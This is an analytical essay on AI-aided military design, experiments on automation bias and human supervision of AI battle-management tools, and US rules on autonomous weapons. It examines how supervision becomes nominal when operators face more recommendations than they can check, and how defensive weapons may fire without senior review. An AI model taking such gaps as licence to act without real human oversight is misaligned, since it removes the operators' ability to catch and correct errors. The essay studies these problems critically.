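An aircraft is harder to design than an antenna because its parts affect one another. A stronger wing weighs more, so the aircraft needs a bigger motor, which needs a heavier battery, which the wing must carry. *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* (Neema, 2020) describes the usual method. Managers set goals for range, speed and payload, split the problem among specialist teams, and then have to fit the teams' results together, build the aircraft and test it. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager at DARPA, called current methods "largely manual, costly, and inefficient" and said that projects sometimes took decades (DARPA, 2019).

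DARPA's Symbiotic Design programme, which ran until about 2024, paired engineers with AI "co-designers" to shorten this work to months. In one challenge, teams had to design an uncrewed aircraft for missions that tested its agility, endurance and accuracy. The University of Pennsylvania's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems* says that competitors received a list of components with their specifications and a few starting designs. The Pennsylvania team then tried three search strategies. People had therefore chosen the aircraft's purpose, the parts it could use and the starting points for the search.

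A group led by Vanderbilt University worked on both aircraft and underwater craft. *DARPA SDCPS*, a researcher's own summary, reports a 46% reduction in drag and a surrogate model that made the calculations 100 times faster with an average error of 1.85%. The drag figure depends on the starting shape, since a crude hull is much easier to improve than one engineers have already refined. These results come from software, and DARPA does not appear to have published flight tests of aircraft designed this way.

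An average error of 1.85% sounds harmless, but a search tends to pick the designs that the surrogate flatters most. Suppose 1,000 designs would all really fly for 60 minutes, and the surrogate's errors follow a normal distribution. An average error of 1.85% then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3%. The highest of 1,000 random errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the winning design would seem to fly for

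60 × (1 + 3.2 × 0.023) = about 64 minutes

although it was no better than the rest. Engineers can catch this by checking the winners in the slower simulator before they build anything.

The contractor Galois built another fast model for the programme. Galois' *The Need for Speed* compares the model to a virtual wind tunnel. The company says the model can simulate conditions that are difficult to create physically, such as the pressure on a submarine at an unknown depth. Engineers would have little data for checking the model's answers in those conditions.

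### What armed forces built in 2025 and 2026

Most of the new equipment that armed forces have described publicly involves 3D printing, AI inside the product, or both. Neither means that an algorithm designed the equipment. A printer makes whatever shape is in the file, and a person may have drawn that shape.

SOFREP's *US Army’s 3D-Printed SPARTA Drone Brings Rapid Intel, Surveillance, and Recon* describes how soldiers asked the Army Research Laboratory for a light drone that they could repair and adapt themselves, and how the laboratory's engineers had prototypes in the field within months. KFYI's *Army Unveils First 3D-Printed Engine For Drones* (2026) credits the same laboratory with a printed engine for another drone, VICTOR. Army cyber soldiers also spent more than a year developing printed drones and their software in-house, according to Perez's *Army Cyber Capability Developers and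 Cyber Warfare Battalion collaborate on drone dominance*.

When soldiers used AI, it was usually part of what they made. CBN News' *Drones, Data, and the Soldiers Rewriting Warfare* reports that Ryan Giallonardo, a Pennsylvania National Guard officer who works in software, built a model that recognises crashed drones so that troops can recover them. In Georgia, Sergeant First Class Scott Kibby noticed that removing a vehicle's periscope left a hole. He had the idea of using it for a box that holds a drone's antennas, so the pilot could stay inside. In the September 2026 Military Times headline "Airmen design AI-powered shotgun for last-ditch drone defense", the designers are also people.

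An Air Force team called Black Phoenix came closer to algorithmic design. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Researchers Design, Build and Fly Drone in 24 Hours* reports that software from the start-up Titan produced the shape of a drone's body from its weight, power, dimensions and payload in less than ten minutes. The team then printed the parts, assembled the drone and flew it. The team had already tried the method in Southwest Asia "with some success".

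The table compares these examples by the three degrees of self-design: an algorithm can propose a tool for people to accept, regenerate it between missions, or change it during use.

| Equipment | What the algorithm did | What people did | Degree reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Technology 5 antenna | Searched for a shape | Set the requirements, chose, built and tested | Proposal |
| Sussex circuit | Set the connections on a real chip | Built the test equipment and wrote the score | Proposal |
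| Princeton chips | Proposed layouts | Set the target, corrected faults, had samples made | Proposal |
| DARPA's aircraft challenge | Searched for designs | Set the missions, supplied parts and starting designs | Proposal |
| Black Phoenix drone | Shaped the body | Chose the payload, printed, assembled and flew | Can regenerate between missions |
| SPARTA drone | No reported design role | Designed, printed and repaired | None |

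None of this equipment redesigns itself in use. The Black Phoenix drone is also less adaptive than the missiles in Robert Work's example, which receive new software after meeting an unfamiliar defence. The drone's design software shapes a body for a new load, but people have to notice what went wrong on the last flight and decide what to change.

### Whether passing the tests is enough

Engineers disagree about whether to use a part that nobody can explain. Those in favour can point out that tests also decide whether ordinary equipment enters service. A satellite operator needs to know how strong an antenna's signal is in each direction, and can measure this without knowing why the wire bends where it does. Understanding a design doesn't guarantee safety either. Specialists already understood the timing error in Patriot's computer when the system failed to intercept a Scud at Dhahran.

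The argument against is that a test covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and an explanation helps people decide which conditions matter. An engineer who knows that a circuit's timing depends on temperature will test it hot and cold. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) describes an algorithm that was supposed to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. An evolved circuit of this kind can rely on electrical noise from a nearby source. If it does, it would pass every test in the laboratory where it evolved but might stop working in a truck. ZME Science raises the same worry about AI-designed chips in vehicles and communication systems, where an unforeseen failure could be serious.

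Wider testing is often practical for a finished part. Suppose engineers want to test a circuit at five temperatures and three supply voltages, on ten chips, with four kinds of radio interference. That makes 600 combinations, which take 50 minutes at five seconds each. If the algorithm had to run all 600 on every candidate, the 250,000 evaluations in the Sussex experiment would take almost 24 years. Designers therefore have to score candidates under a few conditions and test the winner under many, and the winner may fail those later tests.

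Thompson proposed a less demanding compromise: evolving the circuit on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures. A circuit that relied on a quirk of one chip would score poorly on the others. He did not claim this was certain to work, because the circuits still would not be tested under every combination of conditions.

An enemy can also look for conditions that the testers missed. If a circuit is sensitive to a certain radio frequency, random tests may never reveal the sensitivity, but an enemy who captures the circuit can try frequencies until it fails.

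Partial understanding can settle some of these doubts. The researchers who later studied the Sussex circuit never fully explained its timing, but they established that the whole circuit returned to a known state during every input cycle, so it was very unlikely to drift into failure after months of normal operation. That finding is useful, though it doesn't show whether the circuit would work on a hot day.

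The argument from testing therefore seems sound for parts like the antenna and the Princeton structures, where known physics predicts the behaviour and measurements confirm it. It is much weaker for a circuit whose behaviour simulators cannot reproduce. An armed force could reasonably use such a circuit where a failure would only be a nuisance, but it should not depend on one to guide an interceptor.

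### Spare parts, repairs and training

A spare part is useful only if it behaves like the original. A workshop can make a second paper-clip antenna from the same drawing and measure it. With the Sussex circuit, a technician who replaced the chip might have to let the algorithm adapt the design to the new one. When Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the chip, recovering perfect performance took 100 generations:

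100 generations × 50 circuits × 5 seconds = 25,000 seconds

or about seven hours, and the technician would need the original test equipment.

Finding a fault would also be harder. Technicians normally divide equipment into sections with known functions and check the signal between them, but an evolved circuit may have no such sections. On the Sussex chip, connecting a probe to an internal signal sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it working. A field unit would probably have to replace the whole module, and so carry more expensive spares. A soldier could not tell by eye whether a bend in an oddly shaped antenna was damage or part of the design, so the unit would need a template or a simple signal test.

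Printed drones are easier to repair if they share a design. A SPARTA drone costs just over $1,000, and a unit can print its airframe in less than 24 hours and move the electronics from a crashed drone into the new body. If software designed a different body for every mission, 20 drones might have 20 kinds of wing, and a wing salvaged from one would not fit another. The unit would also have to record which design file belonged to which drone.

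Local modifications are riskier when an algorithm has removed all the material that was unnecessary in simulation. SPARTA's engineers designed its airframe to absorb damage in a crash. An algorithm set to minimise weight, with no crash requirement, would tend to remove the material needed for this. A soldier who later added a heavier camera might overload a part with no spare strength. To change such a design safely, the unit needs the original goals, limits and simulator as well as the printing file. The antenna team managed its redesign in a month partly because it had all of these and knew how to use them.

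The Army now runs a three-week course in 3D printing and drone piloting, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army unit deploys drone assembled completely in-house*. Three weeks may be enough to learn to print a replacement drone arm, but judging whether an unfamiliar design is safe takes other skills, such as listing every condition the part must survive and noticing which ones the tests left out. More troops may soon need these skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command in which operators and engineers would adapt equipment together, though MeriTalk reports that the command is about a year away.

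Specialists will also need to keep their older skills. Sengupta wants to leave routine design to software so that people are free to invent, but he relies on human designers to correct the software's mistakes. Designers have traditionally learned to recognise a bad amplifier by designing many routine ones, so an armed force that hands over the routine work will need another way to train the people who check it.

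## Experiments with people who supervise automated systems

A person supervising an automated defence may have ten seconds to check a target, while an engineer can spend a day checking an odd-looking circuit. Researchers and the US Air Force have tested how people use a machine's advice when time is short. Most of the subjects sat at a screen and knew that nobody would die if they made a mistake.

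### Aircraft identification in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. About 1,000 people took part in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn were looking for automation bias, the excessive reliance on a machine that Hawley saw in Patriot crews, and for algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's answer when they would do better to accept it.

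Participants first practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or wholly obscured. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct.

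People changed their answers 23% of the time, and how often they did so depended somewhat on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores would switch in 20% of the rounds with AI advice, rising to 25% for people with more background, then falling to 16% for those with the most. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

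Switching answers is an awkward measure of bias, because people should switch when good advice corrects a mistake. The drop to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people ignored good suggestions. The study's appendix gives some evidence against this. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

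The top of the curve is based on few people, since the average index score was 0.23, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Participants also averaged just 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but an operator who has trained for months has more reason to trust their own judgment.

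A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and background. According to Defense One (2026), the researchers wanted to know whether the pressures of battle would make military people more likely to trust faulty advice. The result ran contrary to that fear. This is encouraging, but the cadets answered a survey in May 2025 without the pressures of battle, and most had not yet spent years working with one system.

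*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* measured over-reliance more directly, in two simulations of decisions about whether to kill where the machine's advice was random and so deserved no trust. Accuracy fell by about 20% in both. Participants were more willing to change their minds when their first answer had been wrong. They were also less willing to change an identification from civilian ally to enemy than the reverse, so bad advice was less likely to make them attack an ally than spare an enemy, which for a missile defence crew would mean letting a missile through.

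### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. It calls the experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force claimed that software made decisions seven times faster in the first experiment, held in 2025. The colonel in charge told Breaking Defense that machine errors were "on par with human error, not bad for a week's worth of coding".

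In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, crews and software planned which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets. Crews without AI produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate 400 times higher. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project's team, said that not all the software's plans would work, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons, which home in on heat, proposed for use in cloudy weather.

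The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It also mentions that only 70% of the recommendations were valid in one case, though one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude and the department could both be right if the crews made as many mistakes as the software, but neither said how many the crews made.

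In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on less familiar problems, such as protecting a disabled warship that was drifting. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's account for the Air Force, reports that they took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and the experiment was meant to develop these tools. Henley's account does not give the number of participants, the criteria for a viable plan or the scores of the other tools, or say whether the scorers knew which plans came from software.

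In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, acknowledged that the software had several advantages. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand and forgot some of it when they had to make decisions. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. A fairer comparison would give a crew an equally well-prepared briefing and a problem from its own field.

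DASH-3 was also a weak test of the mistake Claude described. Its simulation did not fully include the weather, so organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The Air Force has since linked several tools. In May 2026, one tool identified objects, another matched weapons to them and another wrote the plans. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one had taken, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors can accumulate when tools are linked. If each of the three is right 97% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoils the plan, about 91% of the plans will be sound (0.97 × 0.97 ×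 0.97). ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a DASH event held after the third DASH experiment collected data on workload, but does not give the share of plans that were workable.

The published DASH figures don't show how often battle managers caught bad plans from the software. Henley reports that trust grew during DASH-3. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. Her judgment sounds reasonable, since she treated the plans as drafts, but a few days of good results can make people careless.

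*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

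### When an update makes the team worse

People who use a tool long enough learn when to doubt it, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game in which paid online workers inspected boxes for defects. An AI assistant called Marvin suggested an answer, which the workers could accept or reject in favour of a slower option that was always right. They could not learn to judge the boxes themselves, because the researchers had assigned the correct answers at random.

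Accepting a correct suggestion earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and the slower option earned nothing. Since Marvin was right 80% of the time, a worker who accepted everything would on average earn

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents

per box. To make money, a worker had to notice a pattern in the errors, for example that Marvin was wrong about blue squares, and use the slower option for those.

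After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version that made no new kinds of error (it might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for instance), and they did better than before. Others got an equally accurate version that failed on some boxes Marvin had previously classified correctly. These workers did worse than those whose assistant had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern of errors again.

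Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) ÷ Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one, and x is a case. A equals 1 if a version's advice on that case is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 1 means the update adds no errors, and 0 means the new version is wrong on every case the old version got right.

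Suppose a system classifies 100 radar tracks as friendly or hostile. The old version gets 80 right, and the operator has learned which 20 to check by hand. The new version gets 85 right, made up of 70 of the original 80 and 15 of the other 20. Its compatibility is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875. An operator who keeps the old habits will accept all 10 new mistakes and waste time checking 15 tracks that the system now gets right. At the rates in the game, switching to the more accurate version would reduce earnings on the 100 tracks from $3.20 to $1.20.

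Real classifiers can have much lower compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. For one model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard measure of performance rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40, meaning that the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

Developers can reduce this problem during training by changing the quantity that they ask the algorithm to minimise:

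L_c = L + λ_c × D

L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version handled correctly, and λ_c sets the weight of the extra penalty. In the researchers' tests, the first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but further ones reduced it more. A commander may therefore have to choose between the more accurate classifier and the more familiar one.

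Later work tried to tailor updates to each user. The results in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) were uneven. In one test, a version of the method improved the trade-off by 72% for one group of users but worsened it by 21% for another, and the average effect was slightly negative. Choosing the best version for each user gave an average gain of about 13%, though results again varied widely. Personal versions would also be awkward for a military crew, because two operators at the same console might have to remember different weaknesses in the system.

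The box game makes learning unusually easy because workers got feedback after every decision. An air defence crew may wait months for a real attack and may never find out whether a track it ignored was a threat, so an incompatible update could cause trouble for longer in the field than in the game.

### Forty recommendations a minute

Take a hypothetical operator who receives 40 recommendations a minute and needs 10 seconds to check each one:

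60 seconds ÷ 10 seconds = 6 checks a minute

6 ÷ 40 = 15%

Checking every recommendation would take seven people. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, two errors arrive each minute. One operator who checks recommendations at random and never misjudges one will catch an error about once every three minutes.

Supervision is real if the operator has the time, information and authority to change a decision, and nominal if the operator approves it without a chance to judge it. In the example, at most 15% of the supervision is real, even if a log shows the same approval beside all 40 recommendations. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes how a pilot who supervises drones may, in the rush, overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly listed as a target.

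The software in DASH-2 was faster still. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and one person checking at the same pace of six a minute could look at about 6% of them. But those solutions covered only about 20 problems, and each problem needed one plan. A battle manager with three minutes per problem could check 18 of its 300 options and choose one with some care. The only drawback of leaving the other options unchecked would be that one of them might have been better.

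This loss of control is less obvious, because the software's ranking determines which 18 the battle manager sees. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that armed forces that reward speed and volume will narrow a commander's choices before the commander notices they had a choice. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* similarly warns of errors of omission, in which leaders fail to act because the software recommended nothing.

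A missile defence crew has less freedom than a planner because each incoming missile may need its own decision. If so, the 15% limit applies directly, and the crew cuts that officials and contractors have suggested for Golden Dome would make it harder to meet. A commander could test supervision by planting known errors in an exercise and counting how many the crew stops. Stopping 15% of them would suggest the crew was doing no better than random checks.

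### Making the job manageable

Approving actions in groups is the most direct way to reduce the load. If the operator in the example could judge 10 similar recommendations in 15 seconds, one person could cover all 40. This works best when the whole group depends on one judgment, such as whether a raid has begun, and less well when each recommendation could be wrong for its own reason. If 1 recommendation in 200 is wrong, a group of 10 has about a 5% chance of containing an error, and a group of 40 has about an 18% chance. None of the experiments described here tested group approval, so its effect on real crews is uncertain.

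People can also set limits beforehand, when they have hours to think. A rule that forbids infrared-guided weapons under cloud would have stopped the error in DASH-2, and software can apply it to 6,000 plans as easily as to six. The improvement from 70% to more than 90% after one adjustment suggests a few fixes can remove many bad recommendations. But the organisers identified that adjustment after seeing the results. A limit doesn't prevent failures that nobody has thought of, and a strict limit may block the right action in an unusual attack.

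Showing a confidence score for each recommendation could help the operator choose which six to check. If the two wrong ones usually had the lowest scores, checking the six lowest would catch most of them. There is only modest evidence that people use such information well. Horowitz and Kahn's participants followed an AI described as extensively tested only about two percentage points more often than one described as still in testing. Participants with perfect practice scores made more use of this description, switching 20% of the time for the tested AI and 16% for the other, while those with low scores largely ignored it. However, the description applied to the AI as a whole, and a score beside each recommendation might work better.

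More information can also increase trust without improving judgment. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which trust in military AI varied with the stakes, the person and the information on the interface. A commenter on the page took the results to mean that people trusted the AI more when they could see its inputs. Greater trust is an improvement only if seeing the inputs also helps people reject bad advice.

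Practice with failures is more promising, because it teaches people where a tool goes wrong. Bansal's workers learned Marvin's weaknesses by seeing its mistakes. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions in a row, but the study had no group that saw early failures, so it does not prove that seeing them would have helped. Too many staged failures may do harm. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail, and a crew that practises on a tool that is wrong half the time may reject good advice from the real one. Instructors could prevent some of this distrust by telling crews how often the errors occur in normal use.

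### Loss of skill and manual drills

An operator can check a machine's answer only if he could have reached a reasonable answer himself. Hawley found that Patriot operators lost the skills to do this as the computer took over the work. Regular drills without the software are the usual remedy, and some indirect evidence supports them. Horowitz and Kahn's participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice picture wrong. The experienced radiologists also resisted bad suggestions better than the beginners. However, neither study randomly assigned people to manual drills, so the skilled participants may have differed in other ways.

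Turning the software off may not restore independent judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost its help. The errors did not fade over the following trials, and they spread to ambiguous examples. A crew that has spent a year with a faulty classifier might therefore practise its mistakes during a manual drill. Instructors would need correct answers from another source, such as recorded flights whose identity they know.

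Manual practice should probably also take place when crews are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a 2025 experiment in which software pointed out possible targets to people looking for underwater threats. The software did not improve performance when people were alert. It kept detection from getting worse as they tired, but they grew more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who feels sure is therefore a poor judge of whether a recommendation needs checking. A night drill could show crews this, although extra drills could make the problem worse for those already short of sleep.

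Drills can preserve people's ability to recognise a bad plan and to carry on more slowly if the software stops working, though practice won't enable anyone to write ten plans in eight seconds. A unit that doesn't expect to need these skills may find it hard to justify the time for drills, particularly if years pass without a failure.

### After a redesign

When engineers redesign a tool, its returning operators first need to know which mistakes are new. Telling them that accuracy has risen from 80% to 85% is little help and may encourage misplaced trust. In the radar example, a useful briefing would describe the 10 tracks that the old version classified correctly and the new one does not, which might all be slow aircraft near the coast. The crew could then practise on similar tracks before relying on the update.

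The operator also needs to know whether the displays and limits still mean the same thing. If alerts marked "90% confident" used to be right nine times in ten and are now right seven times in ten, the habit of accepting them becomes dangerous. Old habits also become dangerous if engineers have changed the point at which the software acts without approval. The briefing should list the conditions the testers covered and include instructions for returning to the previous version if the new one behaves oddly.

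This is practical for a tool that changes twice a year, but much less practical for one that changes every night or during a mission. It might help to run the old version in the background and alert the operator whenever the two versions disagree. In the radar example, they would disagree on 25 of the 100 tracks, including all 10 new errors. The operator would also have to check the 5 tracks that both versions get wrong, which he already knows to distrust. At 40 tracks a minute, these 30 checks per 100 tracks would come to 12 checks a minute, enough work for two operators. A crew with only one operator would do better to keep the old version until the crew has trained on the new one.

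## The American rules on autonomous weapons and who is responsible

An operator who has time to check only some of a machine's recommendations may still be held responsible for the rest. The main American rules on how much a weapon may do by itself are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for designing, testing and approving autonomous weapons but does not ban them.

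Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft.

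Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which it is hard to tell whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A commander sends drones against a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Missile defence has a similar problem. A captain who orders a ship to engage a salvo of 60 missiles has arguably selected a specific group. If the computer also fires at a 61st object that appears a minute later, it has selected that target itself.

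### What the directive requires

The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances, so the vagueness is deliberate. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. An officer who switches on automatic fire after judging that a raid has begun could meet this standard without looking at any of the targets.

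The Pentagon's directive allows weapons with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, and it does not rule out weapons that nobody supervises. Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Two of them, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, take part in both decisions. The third is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify that trained operators can understand its controls, that lawyers have reviewed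 it, and that the tests included realistic enemy interference. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes still require testing to check that critical safety features work as before. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. These requirements partly conflict, because every quick change creates another version to test.

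A recent audit suggests that project teams do not always plan for monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But the directive requires monitoring of autonomous weapons, so any weapon team among those three should have known whether its project would be monitored.

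The directive does not apply to cyber tools. It would cover a missile that chose and destroyed an enemy launcher by itself, but not malicious code that disabled the same launcher. It does apply to jammers, but a weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force that does not work by physical impact) against equipment needs no senior review, even if nobody supervises it. The 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer that learns new countermeasures in flight could therefore enter service without senior review, though it would still need testing.

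### The exemption for defensive weapons

Some defensive weapons are also exempt from senior review. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, and its targets must be equipment, not people. It must provide local defence for an installation with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The exemption allows networked defence, so the weapon can be some distance from what it protects.

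These conditions describe cases where defenders could die waiting for approval and the target is usually an object with nobody inside. But in military usage, "equipment" normally includes crewed aircraft. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably meet the conditions, although Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003.

In 2023 the Pentagon extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This extension does not require the attack to be sudden or large. A gun on an uncrewed boat would be exempt even if its operator had ten minutes to consider a single slow drone, while the same gun on a crewed ship might not be. This seems backwards, since the boat has no crew to protect. The reason may be that an uncrewed boat has no sailors who could defend it by hand.

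Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review. They skip only the two decisions by senior officials and go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process instead.

### A ship's gun, a national shield and a defence that retrains itself

A Phalanx gun firing at missiles fits the exemption easily. The crew can override it, the missile carries nobody, the ship has people aboard and the attack lasts seconds. The exemption fits less well if the target is a single speedboat. If the crew first see the boat 4 km away, it takes more than three minutes to arrive at 40 knots, which may be long enough for a person to decide whether to fire. On an uncrewed vessel, the gun's operator would have to supervise it by radio. If an enemy jammed the link, nobody could stop the gun, and it might no longer count as supervised.

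Golden Dome meets only some of the conditions. The missiles it would intercept are equipment, an attack could be sudden or very large, and the allowance for networked defence might cover a launcher far from the base it protects. But defending a continent is hardly "local", and a city is not an installation in the usual military sense. Using an orbital interceptor to hit a missile over the country that launched it is even harder to describe as local defence.

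The directive treats a weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes as autonomous. It therefore seems to require senior review of Golden Dome if the system can fire by itself, even if firing requires human approval in peacetime. The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether it agrees. It has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

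A hypothetical gun that defends a crewed base against drones and retrains its classifier every night would need no senior review, because the exemption depends on how people use the weapon, not on how its software learns. This is a serious weakness, because the exemption makes most sense for a gun like Phalanx, which follows the same rules from one day to the next.

The gun would still need testing after changes. Read strictly, the directive calls for tests of every night's version, but it requires only "appropriate" testing, and testers might reasonably run a quick simulation after a small update. The danger is that small changes add up. If each update changed the classification of a random 1% of objects, then after 90 nights

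1 − 0.99^90 = about 60%

of objects would have changed classification at least once, although no single update looked important. Some would have changed back. Testers could detect the drift by comparing each version with the last one that passed a full test, instead of with the previous night's.

The directive has no separate rule for a gun that learns during an attack, so officials would have to decide whether testing its learning method beforehand was enough.

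### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. It justifies the update by saying that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with unnecessary bureaucracy, while rivals developed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it is unclear whether the new version will keep that requirement.

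The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so what a new version would say is unknown. The revision may be late, or the Pentagon may have kept it private. In April the military revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. If the directive has changed, some members of Congress should know, because a law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days.

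The rules should be reviewed often, for good reasons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon and co-wrote the aircraft identification study, was not very worried about another revision. He expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons, though he also wants Congress to write the human role into law.

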